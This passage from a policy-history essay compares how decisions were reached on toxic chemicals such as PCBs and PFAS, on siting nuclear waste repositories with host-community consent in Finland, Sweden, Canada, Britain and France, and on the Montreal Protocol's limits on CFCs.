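| PCBs | 1937 | 1966 | 1979 (US ban) | 42 | 13 |
| PFOS | 1975 | 2000 | 2009 (treaty listing) | 34 | 9 |
| PFOA | 1961 | 2001 | 2019 (treaty listing) | 58 | 18 |

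In each row, about 70% of the delay came before the public knew of the hazard. Choosing different dates would change the figure somewhat, but for these chemicals, governments' ignorance was apparently a bigger problem than their slowness to act.

Measurements in animals and people did the most to end that ignorance. They were effective even before anyone could prove that the chemicals caused disease, because a product found in eagles, babies and blood banks is hard to defend. An independent scientist measured PCBs and published the results. Guy and Taves also published their measurements, in 1976, but they couldn't identify the chemical with certainty without help from the company that made it. DuPont's files became public only through a lawsuit.

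Liability had much less influence at the start. The largest American settlement over PCBs, $700 million for residents of Anniston, Alabama, came in 2003, a quarter of a century after Monsanto stopped making them. Fear of lawsuits had a small effect earlier, when Monsanto made its customers promise in 1972 to cover any claims. For a 3M executive in 1975, a $10.3 billion bill due in 2023 would have had a present value of only about $400 million at a discount rate of 7%, even if anyone could have foreseen it. Liability had a large effect once the bill was close. In December 2022, facing thousands of claims, 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, although no regulator had ordered it to.

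Substitutes made each chemical easier to give up, but they reduced the hazard less when they were chemically similar to what they replaced. Mineral oil and silicone fluids were real alternatives to PCBs in transformers. Restricting whole classes of chemicals is meant to prevent harmful substitutions, but it can't explain why any of these delays ended, because the only attempt on this scale has not yet been voted on.

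The two groups score differently on the four outcomes:

| Outcome | PCBs | PFAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decision taken | Yes, nationally in the 1970s and by treaty in 2001 | For PFOS, PFOA and some others, but not for most of the class |
| Kept in force | Yes | Treaty listings yes; several US water limits are in doubt |
| Carried out | Production has stopped, but disposal is far behind schedule | Partly; a third of EU countries ran no targeted checks in 2020–2025 |
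| Hazard reduced | Yes, but slowly | Yes for PFOS and PFOA in American blood; unclear for the class |

PCB levels in Swedish breast milk fell by about 70% between 1972 and 1997. But in 2018 Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues projected that PCBs could still cause the collapse of more than half of the world's populations of killer whales, which live long and eat at the top of the food chain. Between 1999 and 2018, the average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85%, and that of PFOA by more than 70%. But routine blood tests cover only a small number of PFAS and usually miss trifluoroacetic acid, which is becoming more common in rain and groundwater, partly because some newer refrigerants break down into it.

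## How host consent produced repositories in some countries and not in others

Regulators can restrict a chemical without asking any particular town, but a nuclear waste repository has to be built in a particular place. Finland and Sweden first picked drilling sites by geology alone, and turned to host consent only after residents drove the drillers away.

### Finland's timetable

Finland started up four reactors between 1977 and 1980 and expected to send the waste abroad. Two of them, at Loviisa, were Soviet, and the Soviet Union took back their spent fuel. The other two, on the island of Olkiluoto in the municipality of Eurajoki, belonged to a private company called TVO, which couldn't find anyone abroad to take its spent fuel at a price it would pay.

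In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for TVO to choose a disposal site by the end of 2000, have its construction plans ready by 2010 and start burying fuel in about 2020. That year the government also added a duty to prepare for disposal to TVO's operating licences, according to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000). Because Finnish law makes reactor owners carry out disposal as well as pay for it, a utility that fell behind could not have sued the government for failing to collect its fuel, as American utilities could.

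In January 1984 TVO announced test drilling in Lavia, a municipality with no nuclear industry, without consulting anyone there. The local council voted that month against cooperating, and TVO gave up. It tried the same approach in Ikaalinen in 1986 and gave up again. TVO had no legal power to force a municipality to accept drilling, so it began to look for councils that might be favourable. The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the host municipality a veto by forbidding the government to approve a nuclear facility unless the local council supported it.

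In 1980, Eurajoki obtained a written assurance from TVO that the company would not bury the plant's waste there. The council narrowly reaffirmed its opposition in December 1993 but changed its mind a year later. Parliament had just banned the export of nuclear waste, so the fuel would have to stay in Finland. The ban also ended Loviisa's shipments to Russia and made that town a rival candidate for the repository. In *Waiting for the Nuclear Renaissance*, Darst and Dawson (2010) report that Eurajoki's council expected to lose over $2 million a year in tax revenue if the repository went elsewhere.

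In May 1999 Eurajoki offered to host the repository if it was the only candidate. Posiva, which the two reactor owners had set up to handle disposal, applied for approval the same month. The council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000, and the government approved the project on December 21, ten days before the deadline it had set in 1983. Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, with 37 members absent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*. The approval would lapse if Posiva did not apply for a construction licence within 15 years.

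Posiva started tunnelling in 2004, at first for research, and received its construction licence in 2015. In December 2021 it applied for a licence to operate the repository, called Onkalo. The ministry asked STUK, the nuclear safety regulator, for an opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline several times. STUK and its outside experts have spent over 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). On August 4, 2026 STUK announced that the facility met the safety requirements, and on October 22 the government granted the licence, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository.

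The licence allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence expires at the end of 2070, but Posiva expects to go on burying fuel until the 2120s. At the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, it could bury at most about 2,600 before it needs a new licence from a later government.

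Posiva can't bury any fuel until it has finished testing the equipment and STUK has inspected the facility. In August the company hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026), but in October it declined to give a starting date. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected start of disposal. Finland therefore only half deserves its reputation for keeping to its timetable, because it chose the site on time but will start burying fuel about seven years late.

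### Sweden's longer argument

In 1977 Sweden's parliament passed the Stipulation Act, which barred owners from loading fuel into a new reactor until they had shown an "absolutely safe" way of dealing with the waste. They already had reactors under construction, so failing to produce a plan would have been very expensive. Their engineers came up with the design that Finland later adopted, in which copper canisters sit in clay deep inside hard rock.

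Finding the rock was harder. SKB, the industry's waste company, drilled test holes around the country in the early 1980s, met protests in one place after another, and stopped drilling in 1985. At Kynnefjäll, a hill in western Sweden, residents took turns keeping watch from a hut for almost 20 years in case the drillers came.

SKB gradually gave up looking for the best site, as Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen (2021) describe in *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel*. In 1986 it accepted that factors other than geology could count. By 1992 it had concluded that many places had good enough rock, and it wrote to every municipality in Sweden asking for volunteers. Only a few remote ones were interested. Two of them, Storuman and Malå, held referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left after voters in both said no.

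SKB then approached municipalities that already had nuclear facilities, and had much more success. Tierp, the last candidate without a nuclear facility, withdrew in 2002. The remaining two, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, both agreed to detailed investigations. Because both municipalities were willing, SKB could choose between them based on geology. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, where the rock was drier and had fewer cracks.

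Östhammar was a demanding host. It used money from the national waste fund to hire experts to check SKB's work, and it insisted on unlimited access to the results before agreeing to the investigation. Between 2011 and 2013 it ran courses for its representatives on subjects from thermodynamics to environmental ethics. Environmental groups also received funding, and some of their objections were serious. Critics argued that the copper canisters might corrode faster than SKB expected, and in 2018 an environmental court advised the government that SKB needed better evidence on them.

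SKB supplied more evidence, the council approved the repository in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022. Construction began in January 2025, but disposal is unlikely to begin before the late 2030s.

Kari and colleagues call the Finnish arrangement a "bystander partnership". Eurajoki received no money for its own reviews and left safety entirely to the regulator, STUK, which its residents trust much more than they trust the government. This was quicker than the Swedish process, but it depends more heavily on one regulator being right. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Lessons from Nuclear Waste Siting* (2022), the historian Arne Kaijser said that nuclear scientists had neglected to examine corrosion caused by radiation until corrosion specialists from outside the industry alerted them to it. Finland uses much the same canister, so Eurajoki may have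 benefited from checks made by Swedish critics.

### Why opponents let it happen

In much of Europe, the nuclear waste debate deadlocked because both sides had reasons to leave the waste where it was. Darst and Dawson argue that the industry feared a fight over a site would do it more harm than the waste problem did. Opponents wanted a solution only if it came with an end to nuclear power, because unsolved waste was one of their best arguments.

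Swedish opponents of nuclear power thought they had already won, because voters had chosen in a 1980 referendum to phase it out by 2010 and a 1984 law banned new reactors. Solving the waste problem therefore did not seem to hurt their cause. In Finland, the Green League pushed for the ban on exporting nuclear waste partly because it expected the ban to make nuclear power harder to expand. Once Eurajoki had volunteered, the Greens could hardly demand exports again or claim that the national government had forced the repository on the town. Only three members of parliament voted against the repository, and none of them were Greens.

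Opponents of nuclear power in Finland and Sweden had miscalculated. Finland's parliament approved a fifth reactor in 2002 by 107 votes to 92, after rejecting one in 1993 by 107 to 90. Sweden's parliament voted in 2010 to let companies replace old reactors. Anti-nuclear groups elsewhere now know this, so they may be less willing to help establish repositories.

### What a veto does

A veto can make a town more willing to take part, because the town can still withdraw later. Suppose a town must decide whether to let geologists investigate, and its residents are equally likely to conclude that the repository would be a gain of $30 million or a loss of $50 million to them. If letting the geologists in commits the town to the repository, the expected loss is $10 million (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 50), and the town should refuse. If the town can withdraw after the investigation, it avoids the possible $50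 million loss, and the expected gain is $15 million (0.5 × 30).

This is option value again, but here it favours taking the first step. It also helps with the problem Fernandez and Rodrik describe, that voters can't tell whether they will win or lose.

The town has to believe that its veto will hold. If *q* is the chance that the national government would override it, the expected gain falls to 15 − 25*q* million dollars, so the town should refuse to let anyone drill if it thinks *q* is above 60%. Nevada had a legal veto over Yucca Mountain, and Congress overrode it within months. Sweden's veto rested partly on promises. SKB officials told Darst and Dawson that the letter of the law did not require a voluntary process, but the company guaranteed that it would respect any refusal, and a minister gave a similar assurance. SKB respected Tierp's refusal in 2002, which showed the remaining towns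 that it would keep its promise.

A developer facing a veto can lose years of work if the town changes its mind, so it has good reason to answer questions and share results. This gives the town a lot of bargaining power, but only while the veto lasts. In Finland the council's veto applies to the government's decision in principle but not to the later construction and operating licences, so Eurajoki could not have used it to stop the project in 2015 or 2026. Posiva did need the council's approval again both times it wanted to enlarge the repository. The second time, in 2009, the council was no longer unanimous.

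### Whether money buys consent

The best-known evidence on compensation comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee arranged interviews with 305 residents, 50.8% of whom said they would accept the repository. Support fell to 24.6% when the interviewers asked the same people to suppose that parliament would also pay every resident a yearly sum. The amount offered varied between respondents, from about $2,200 to $6,500.

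The size of the offer made no clear difference. Interviewers raised the offer for everyone who had refused the first one, and only one person accepted. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Many residents were prepared to take the waste because it had to go somewhere, but they didn't want to sell their consent. Another explanation is that people took a large payment as a sign of danger, though the researchers found little support for this in the interviews.

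The study has limits. It did not randomly assign residents to hear about money or not, so some may have changed their answers because the second question sounded like a bribe. Nobody was going to be paid on the basis of the interview, either. The village also could not approve the project alone. Voters in its canton, Nidwalden, rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002, and Switzerland then abolished the cantonal veto over such facilities.

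Later surveys suggest that the form of compensation matters. In a 2002 study, Carol Mansfield and colleagues found that people preferred public goods to cash in return for accepting an unwanted facility. Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther reported in 2001 that benefits influenced Americans less when the facility was a nuclear waste repository than when it was a more familiar one, such as a prison or a landfill. They also found that safety measures increased acceptance more if they were offered before compensation was discussed.

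Actual host towns have bargained hard over money and stayed enthusiastic. Eurajoki negotiated for a higher property tax rate on the repository and for help with a home for the elderly. Oskarshamn and Östhammar said they would both refuse the repository unless the town that wasn't chosen was compensated too. The resulting agreement was worth about 2 billion kronor (roughly $300 million at the time), and 75% of it went to that town. It is hard to call the money a bribe for taking the waste when most of it goes to the town that doesn't get any.

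All of these payments went to communities, which had usually asked for them, whereas the Swiss interviewers offered cash to individuals who had not asked. Compensation probably works best when residents already think the facility is safe and are discussing a fair share of the benefits. It is unlikely to persuade people who think the facility is dangerous, as Nevada's refusal of federal money suggests.

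### Canada's two hosts

Canada is a better test of consent than the Nordic countries, because its chosen host town has no nuclear industry. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which Canada's nuclear companies fund, invited communities to come forward, and 22 did. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario between the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. The choice required the agreement of both communities.

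Ignace is a former railway and mining town of about 1,200 people. In a community poll in April 2024, 77% of those who voted were in favour, and the council agreed that July. Its hosting agreement is worth about C$170 million over roughly 80 years. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted to let detailed studies go ahead but said it had not yet approved the repository. It also plans to assess the project under its own laws.

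A Canadian repository project had already failed when an Indigenous nation rejected it, although the host town had consented. Ontario Power Generation wanted to bury lower-level radioactive waste at Kincardine, beside one of the world's largest nuclear plants. A poll of residents found 60% support, and the company promised C$35 million over 30 years to Kincardine and four neighbouring municipalities, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Overview of international siting processes* (2013). But the site lies in the traditional territory of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. In January 2020 the nation's members voted against the project by 1,058 to 170, and the company abandoned it after about 15 years of work.

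The spent fuel project still needs federal approval, and disposal isn't due to start until the 2040s. A 2026 proposal to streamline that approval could save time, but it could also weaken the project if people conclude officials have rushed the safety review. Both hosts agreed on the understanding that regulators would examine the site thoroughly.

### Britain runs short of volunteers

Britain copied the Nordic approach in the 2000s, and communities in west Cumbria soon came forward. The area contains Sellafield, which stores most of the country's high-level waste and employs thousands of local people. In January 2013 two borough councils, Copeland and Allerdale, voted to continue the search, which about two thirds of Copeland's residents supported. But Cumbria County Council voted 7 to 3 to stop, which ended the search there because the government had promised to proceed only if both levels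 of local government agreed.

The government started again in 2018 with a new process that gives residents a final say through a test of public support. Several candidate areas have since left the process. The developer dropped Allerdale in 2023 because it had too little suitable rock. In 2024, the council for South Holderness in Yorkshire pulled out less than a month after the area joined. In Lincolnshire, the developer moved the proposed site from a disused gas terminal at Theddlethorpe to farmland a few miles away, and the county council withdrew in June 2025.

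West Cumbria is the only area left, so the developer has little bargaining power and no alternative if the rock there proves unsuitable. In 2025 the government's infrastructure authority gave the project its lowest rating, which means successful delivery appears unachievable. Local politics could also change again, although the county council that said no in 2013 no longer exists.

### France without a veto

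France has made fair progress by offering money and consultation but no local veto. Protests stopped test drilling in 1990. Parliament responded in 1991 with a law ordering 15 years of research. A mediator then toured the country looking for districts willing to host an underground laboratory. The state built the laboratory at Bure, on the border between Meuse and Haute-Marne, two thinly populated départements in the east. Each received about €9 million a year from 1999 to 2006 and around €30 million a year by 2013, or some €155 per inhabitant.

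Cigéo, the repository planned nearby, would take France's most dangerous waste. Andra, the national waste agency, applied for permission to build it in January 2023. Many local politicians support it, but tens of thousands of residents signed a petition in the 2000s for a referendum that never took place. Protesters also occupied a wood above the planned site until police removed them in 2018. French law requires Andra to keep the repository reversible for at least 100 years so that later generations could remove the waste, but this doesn't give current residents a way to refuse the repository.

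If Cigéo opens on schedule, it will be evidence that a determined national government can build a repository without giving the host community a veto. It would be weaker evidence for countries such as the United States, where a hostile state government has many more ways to obstruct a project.

### Objections to host consent

The evidence mostly supports critics who say consent works only where people already depend on nuclear jobs. Darst and Dawson call the successful hosts "nuclear oases", and Kaijser made the same point about Sweden. In Finland, opinion in Eurajoki and Loviisa was evenly split in 1992, but by 1999 over 60% of residents supported the repository. In Kuhmo and Äänekoski, the two candidates without reactors, a slim majority still opposed it in 1999, despite the same publicity campaign.

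By 2010 TVO and Posiva were paying about 90% of Eurajoki's property tax, which came to almost a third of all its tax revenue. A town in that position can still refuse a repository, but refusing would be expensive. However, Eurajoki's residents know more than most people about living next to nuclear facilities, and much of the fuel is already there. Moving it from a pool to the bedrock below arguably makes them safer. Financial dependence is more troubling in a poor town with no such experience. Ignace may be such a case, and Carlsbad, New Mexico, was one when its mines were failing.

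Deciding who counts as the host is harder. The Canadian site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace and outside its boundaries, and Eagle Lake First Nation went to court after the developer turned it down as a host. Towns along the transport routes have no veto either. Sweden gave neighbouring municipalities and Finland's Åland Islands seats on Östhammar's advisory group, but only Östhammar could refuse the repository. Giving more communities a veto is fairer but makes agreement less likely. If each of five communities independently had an 80% chance of saying yes, the chance that all five would agree would be about 33%.

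There is no neutral way to draw the boundary of a host community. Kincardine accepted a repository that the Saugeen Ojibway Nation rejected, and Copeland and Cumbria were similarly divided, with Copeland in favour. A developer can reduce the risk of such disagreements by settling at the start whose agreement it needs, as Canada did for spent fuel after its experience at Kincardine.

Requiring consent can leave a country with no site, as may happen in Britain, but coercion has a poor record too. In November 2003 Italy's government decreed that all the country's nuclear waste would go to the small town of Scanzano Jonico, then backed down after two weeks of protests. Germany dropped Gorleben in 2020 after decades of conflict, and the American attempt at Yucca Mountain ended without a repository. A government that rejects host consent because it might fail has to show that it could impose a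 site and keep it.

Host consent is also more likely to produce a repository when the developer is under pressure to build one. Finnish and Swedish reactor owners had a legal duty to dispose of their waste that they couldn't transfer to anyone else, and the Finnish owners also had a deadline. Britain has given its towns a right to refuse, but the state owns most of the waste, and no company loses its licence if the search takes another 20 years.

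### How the four countries score

| Outcome | Finland | Sweden | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision taken | Yes, in 2000–2001 | Yes, in 2022 | Partly; site chosen in 2024, approvals pending | On deep disposal, but not on a site |
| Kept in force | Yes, for 25 years | Yes, so far | Too early to judge | The policy has lasted, but most candidate sites have gone |
| Carried out | Nearly; built and licensed, but not yet operating | Under construction | No | No |
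| Hazard reduced | Not yet | Not yet | No | No |

Finland and Sweden kept their repository decisions while nuclear policy changed. Sweden went from phasing out its reactors to planning new ones, and Finland's Greens left the government over the fifth reactor without trying to undo the repository. Local agreement probably helped, because cancelling either project would have taken jobs and tax revenue away from a town that had asked for them.

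When Onkalo is full, some time in the next century, it will hold the equivalent of only about 2% of the spent fuel now in storage worldwide.

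## How agreement was reached on ozone-depleting chemicals

Unlike nuclear waste, which a country can bury whatever its neighbours do, CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so no country can protect the ozone layer for long by itself. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs. They signed it 13 years after the first warning, before anyone had shown that CFCs had destroyed any ozone.

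### Chlorine as a catalyst

CFCs reach the stratosphere intact because almost nothing lower down breaks them apart. Once ultraviolet light has freed a chlorine atom there, the atom takes oxygen from a molecule of ozone to form chlorine monoxide, which then loses that oxygen to a stray oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine free to start again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a different compound, so a few parts per billion of chlorine can do serious damage.

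Scientists discovered the danger by accident. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust, worked out that chlorine could set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone, but they knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere. The British scientist James Lovelock had meanwhile found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, argued in *Nature* that CFCs were such a source.

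### The aerosol ban

The United States then used nearly half of the world's CFCs, largely in spray cans. American shoppers reacted before their government did, cutting demand for aerosols by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs, and other companies followed. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health by damaging the ozone layer, so the agency didn't have to prove harm first. The agency banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and American production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95%.

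Giving up CFC aerosols was easy because pump sprays and other propellants already worked. People could also easily picture the feared harm, skin cancer. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also banned CFC aerosols, but most European governments thought the evidence was too weak.

### Why progress stalled

Refrigerators, air conditioners and foams were harder to change. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on CFCs in those products too, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%. CFC makers and their customers formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight the plan. Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November and appointed officials who disliked new regulation. By 1983 the academy had lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4% (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

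Supporters of regulation also couldn't show that large cuts were possible. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Rand Corporation had concluded that the United States could reduce its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the academy put the limit at 50%. The engineers worked for industry, and nobody else knew enough to contradict them.

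International talks also stalled. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFC aerosols, as it had already done. The European Community offered a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little because they had plenty of unused capacity. Each side's proposal put the costs on the other, which is typical of a deadlock.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and data sharing but set no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to keep negotiating limits, with 1987 as the target date.

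### From the ozone hole to Montreal

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. Software had flagged similarly low readings from an American satellite as probable errors.

Benedick (2005), the former chief US negotiator, testified to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone before the ozone collapsed. A government that waited for visible damage would have acted too late.

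CFC use was also growing again, because car air conditioning, refrigeration and foams had made up for the loss of aerosols. Earlier forecasts had usually been based on constant emissions. In 1986 about 150 scientists, in a review led by NASA and other agencies, warned that continued growth would cause large losses of ozone. That September the Alliance and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, accepted international limits. When talks resumed in December, the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%.

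In spring 1987 some of Reagan's officials tried to weaken that proposal, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Many people ridiculed the idea. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action, and Reagan, who had himself had skin cancer, sided with the negotiators.

Britain, France and Italy still wanted to wait, but West Germany, Denmark and Belgium favoured cuts, and Britain had just finished its term in the European Community's rotating presidency. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, partly credits the German Greens, whose entry into parliament had changed German politics.

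The countries that met in Montreal agreed to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and cut it by 50% by 1998. They also froze production of halons, bromine gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years. The 50% cut was a compromise between the American proposal and the freeze the Europeans wanted.

### What the negotiators knew

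When countries signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, the case against CFCs still rested on theory. Benedick testified that 30 years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The few measurements of harmful ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease.

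Scientists had not settled the cause of the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, while others suspected solar activity or a change in winds. The models behind the treaty had not predicted the hole and could not explain it. While the diplomats met, research aircraft were flying into the hole to find the cause. About two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced preliminary results showing high levels of reactive chlorine and the deepest hole so far.

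Wider proof came in March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, another international scientific review, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7–3% of its ozone and that CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic hole. Benedick has a reason to stress the uncertainty in 1987, since it makes his treaty look bolder, but he is right that the treaty came before this proof. Sunstein mistakenly lists the 1988 panel among the findings that prepared the way for the 1987 treaty.

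### Did scientific consensus produce the treaty?

The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that the treaty owed much to an "epistemic community", a network of experts in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem and a view of what to do about it. Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, puts more weight on official assessments. He argues that they changed how governments and companies behaved, although the same findings had not done so when published separately.

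The 1986 review supports Parson's account, because American companies accepted limits within months of it. But British officials kept resisting limits even though they could read the same review, and the United States had earlier banned aerosols on much weaker evidence. Scientific agreement made the danger harder to dismiss, but governments still had to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

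Opponents of the treaty said they were waiting to learn more. But according to Benedick, the British government stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole, and American chemical companies paid for the work instead. If he is right, of the two, only the companies were waiting for evidence.

### The hole as a focusing event

John Kingdon, another political scientist, wrote in the 1980s that major policy changes happen when a "policy window" opens, which requires a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. Thomas Birkland later studied how focusing events, such as oil spills and earthquakes, can open one. The ozone hole was an unusual focusing event because it hurt nobody visibly and developed over several years, but the public learned of it suddenly. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific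 one". The hole frightened people more than a declining trend in ozone had.

The discovery of the ozone hole only partly explains the timing of the agreement. Governments had already agreed to keep negotiating before they heard about the hole. In the United States, an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the EPA in 1984 and won a settlement that required the agency to decide on further CFC rules by 1987. The hole made it much harder to let those deadlines pass. Without the deadlines, the alarm might well have faded, as it did after 1978.

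### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein thinks the main explanation is that the treaty was an extraordinary bargain for the United States. He relies on EPA estimates from the time, which the economist Scott Barrett had reported in an earlier book:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
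| Costs to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent even if no other country acted. Acting alone would delay the damage, so Americans alive in the meantime would get fewer cancers, but growing emissions elsewhere would eventually cancel the gain and leave ozone loss by 2100 almost unchanged. The treaty offered 2.6 times the benefit of acting alone at the same cost, so the United States had good reason to act alone and a stronger reason to persuade other countries to join it.

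The United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by polluting no matter what the others do. Some other countries probably saw less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, especially those where most people have dark skin and a lower risk of skin cancer.

The exact figures deserve some scepticism because they count deaths up to 2165 and use a low discount rate. The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than 5 million skin cancer deaths among Americans without controls, compared with about 200,000 if countries halved their CFCs. In Sunstein's rough estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study that stopped at 2060, the benefits were only about five times the costs, which is still a very good return.

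The estimates came too late to explain why the United States began pressing for cuts. The president's economic advisers produced a similar analysis in 1987, when officials were fighting over a position the country had already taken. Grundmann denies that cost-benefit analysis was decisive and credits a coalition of scientists and officials who overcame the White House's resistance. He relies on Benedick's history of the talks, but Sunstein quotes a senior participant from the same book who calls the advisers' study "a major break". The study probably helped the coalition win an argument it might otherwise have lost.

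A national total also doesn't show who bears the cost. Even if acting alone was worthwhile for the United States as a whole, it didn't restrict the remaining uses of CFCs years earlier, partly because the cost would have fallen on a few companies with European rivals. American producers had already lost about 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban. In a November 1986 article in the *New York Times*, the industry supported international action but promised to resist "premature, unilateral action", according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*. British people presumably had as much to fear from skin cancer as Americans did, but their government listened more to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British exporter of CFCs.

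### DuPont changes its position

DuPont made about half of America's CFCs, and its position moved several times:

| Date | What DuPont did |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health, while lobbying against limits |
| 1979 | Reported that substitutes were possible but would need ten years of research and cost at least twice as much |
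| 1980–1981 | Ended its research on substitutes |
| 1986 | Resumed the research and backed an international limit on CFCs |
| 1987 | Argued that the science justified a limit but not an immediate cut, then supported the treaty |
| March 1988 | Announced that it would stop making CFCs, days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported |

In 1986, DuPont had a financial reason to change its mind about CFC regulation. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for over a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much and face fewer competitors. No customer would pay that while CFCs were still legal, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs.

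The science supported the same decision. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists used standard models to test what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. The company also expected strict American rules if it did nothing. Because all these motives favored the same choice, nobody can measure how much each one mattered.

DuPont asked for a limit at existing levels and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. European producers suspected that it had secretly perfected a substitute, but a company with a substitute should have wanted deep cuts as soon as possible. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) reproduces an email in which Parson traces the printed version of the rumour to a 1993 article based on interviews with ICI executives.

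DuPont's change of position split the industry and made the treaty easier to negotiate, but it can't explain why the treaty required a 50% cut, which DuPont hadn't asked for.

### Rules first, then substitutes

DuPont's spending on substitutes rose and fell with the threat of regulation. The company spent about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It gave up the work within about a year of the threat receding, then started again in 1986 when the threat returned. After the treaty, it committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

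Politics also affected how people interpreted the same facts. At an EPA workshop in mid-1986, DuPont repeated what it had said about substitutes in 1979, because it had done no research in between. In 1979 most listeners had concluded that replacing CFCs was close to hopeless. In 1986, encouraged by campaigners and EPA officials, most listeners concluded that some substitutes would probably work after several years of development and at a higher price.

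According to Parson, the crucial advances came only after governments had agreed to the 50% cut. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. disagrees. In *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), he points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the standard coolant for car air conditioners, as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. He also quotes a lawyer for a car-parts trade group who remembered that the industry knew of usable substitutes before the Senate voted on the treaty.

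Much of this disagreement is about what counts as having a substitute. Chemists knew early which molecules might work, but companies still had to test them for toxicity, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them. The Senate also didn't vote until March 1988, six months after the signing, so the lawyer's recollection doesn't contradict Parson's account.

In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The numbers were low and flat until governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, then rose steeply. Relative to counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, patents increased by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, with a more closely matched comparison group, gave smaller increases of about 135% and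 180%. The rise in patents was gradual and not statistically clear until 1989, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, because they would have rushed to patent those as soon as the agreement was signed.

Dugoua's results fit Parson's account better than Pielke's, although they can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the Ozone Trends Panel six months later. Companies looked seriously for substitutes because they expected regulation. The prospect of substitutes then made a 50% cut seem bearable, and the substitutes themselves later weakened resistance to a complete phase-out. The American cost-benefit estimates also depended on substitutes, because nobody could put a price on giving up CFCs without guessing what would replace them.

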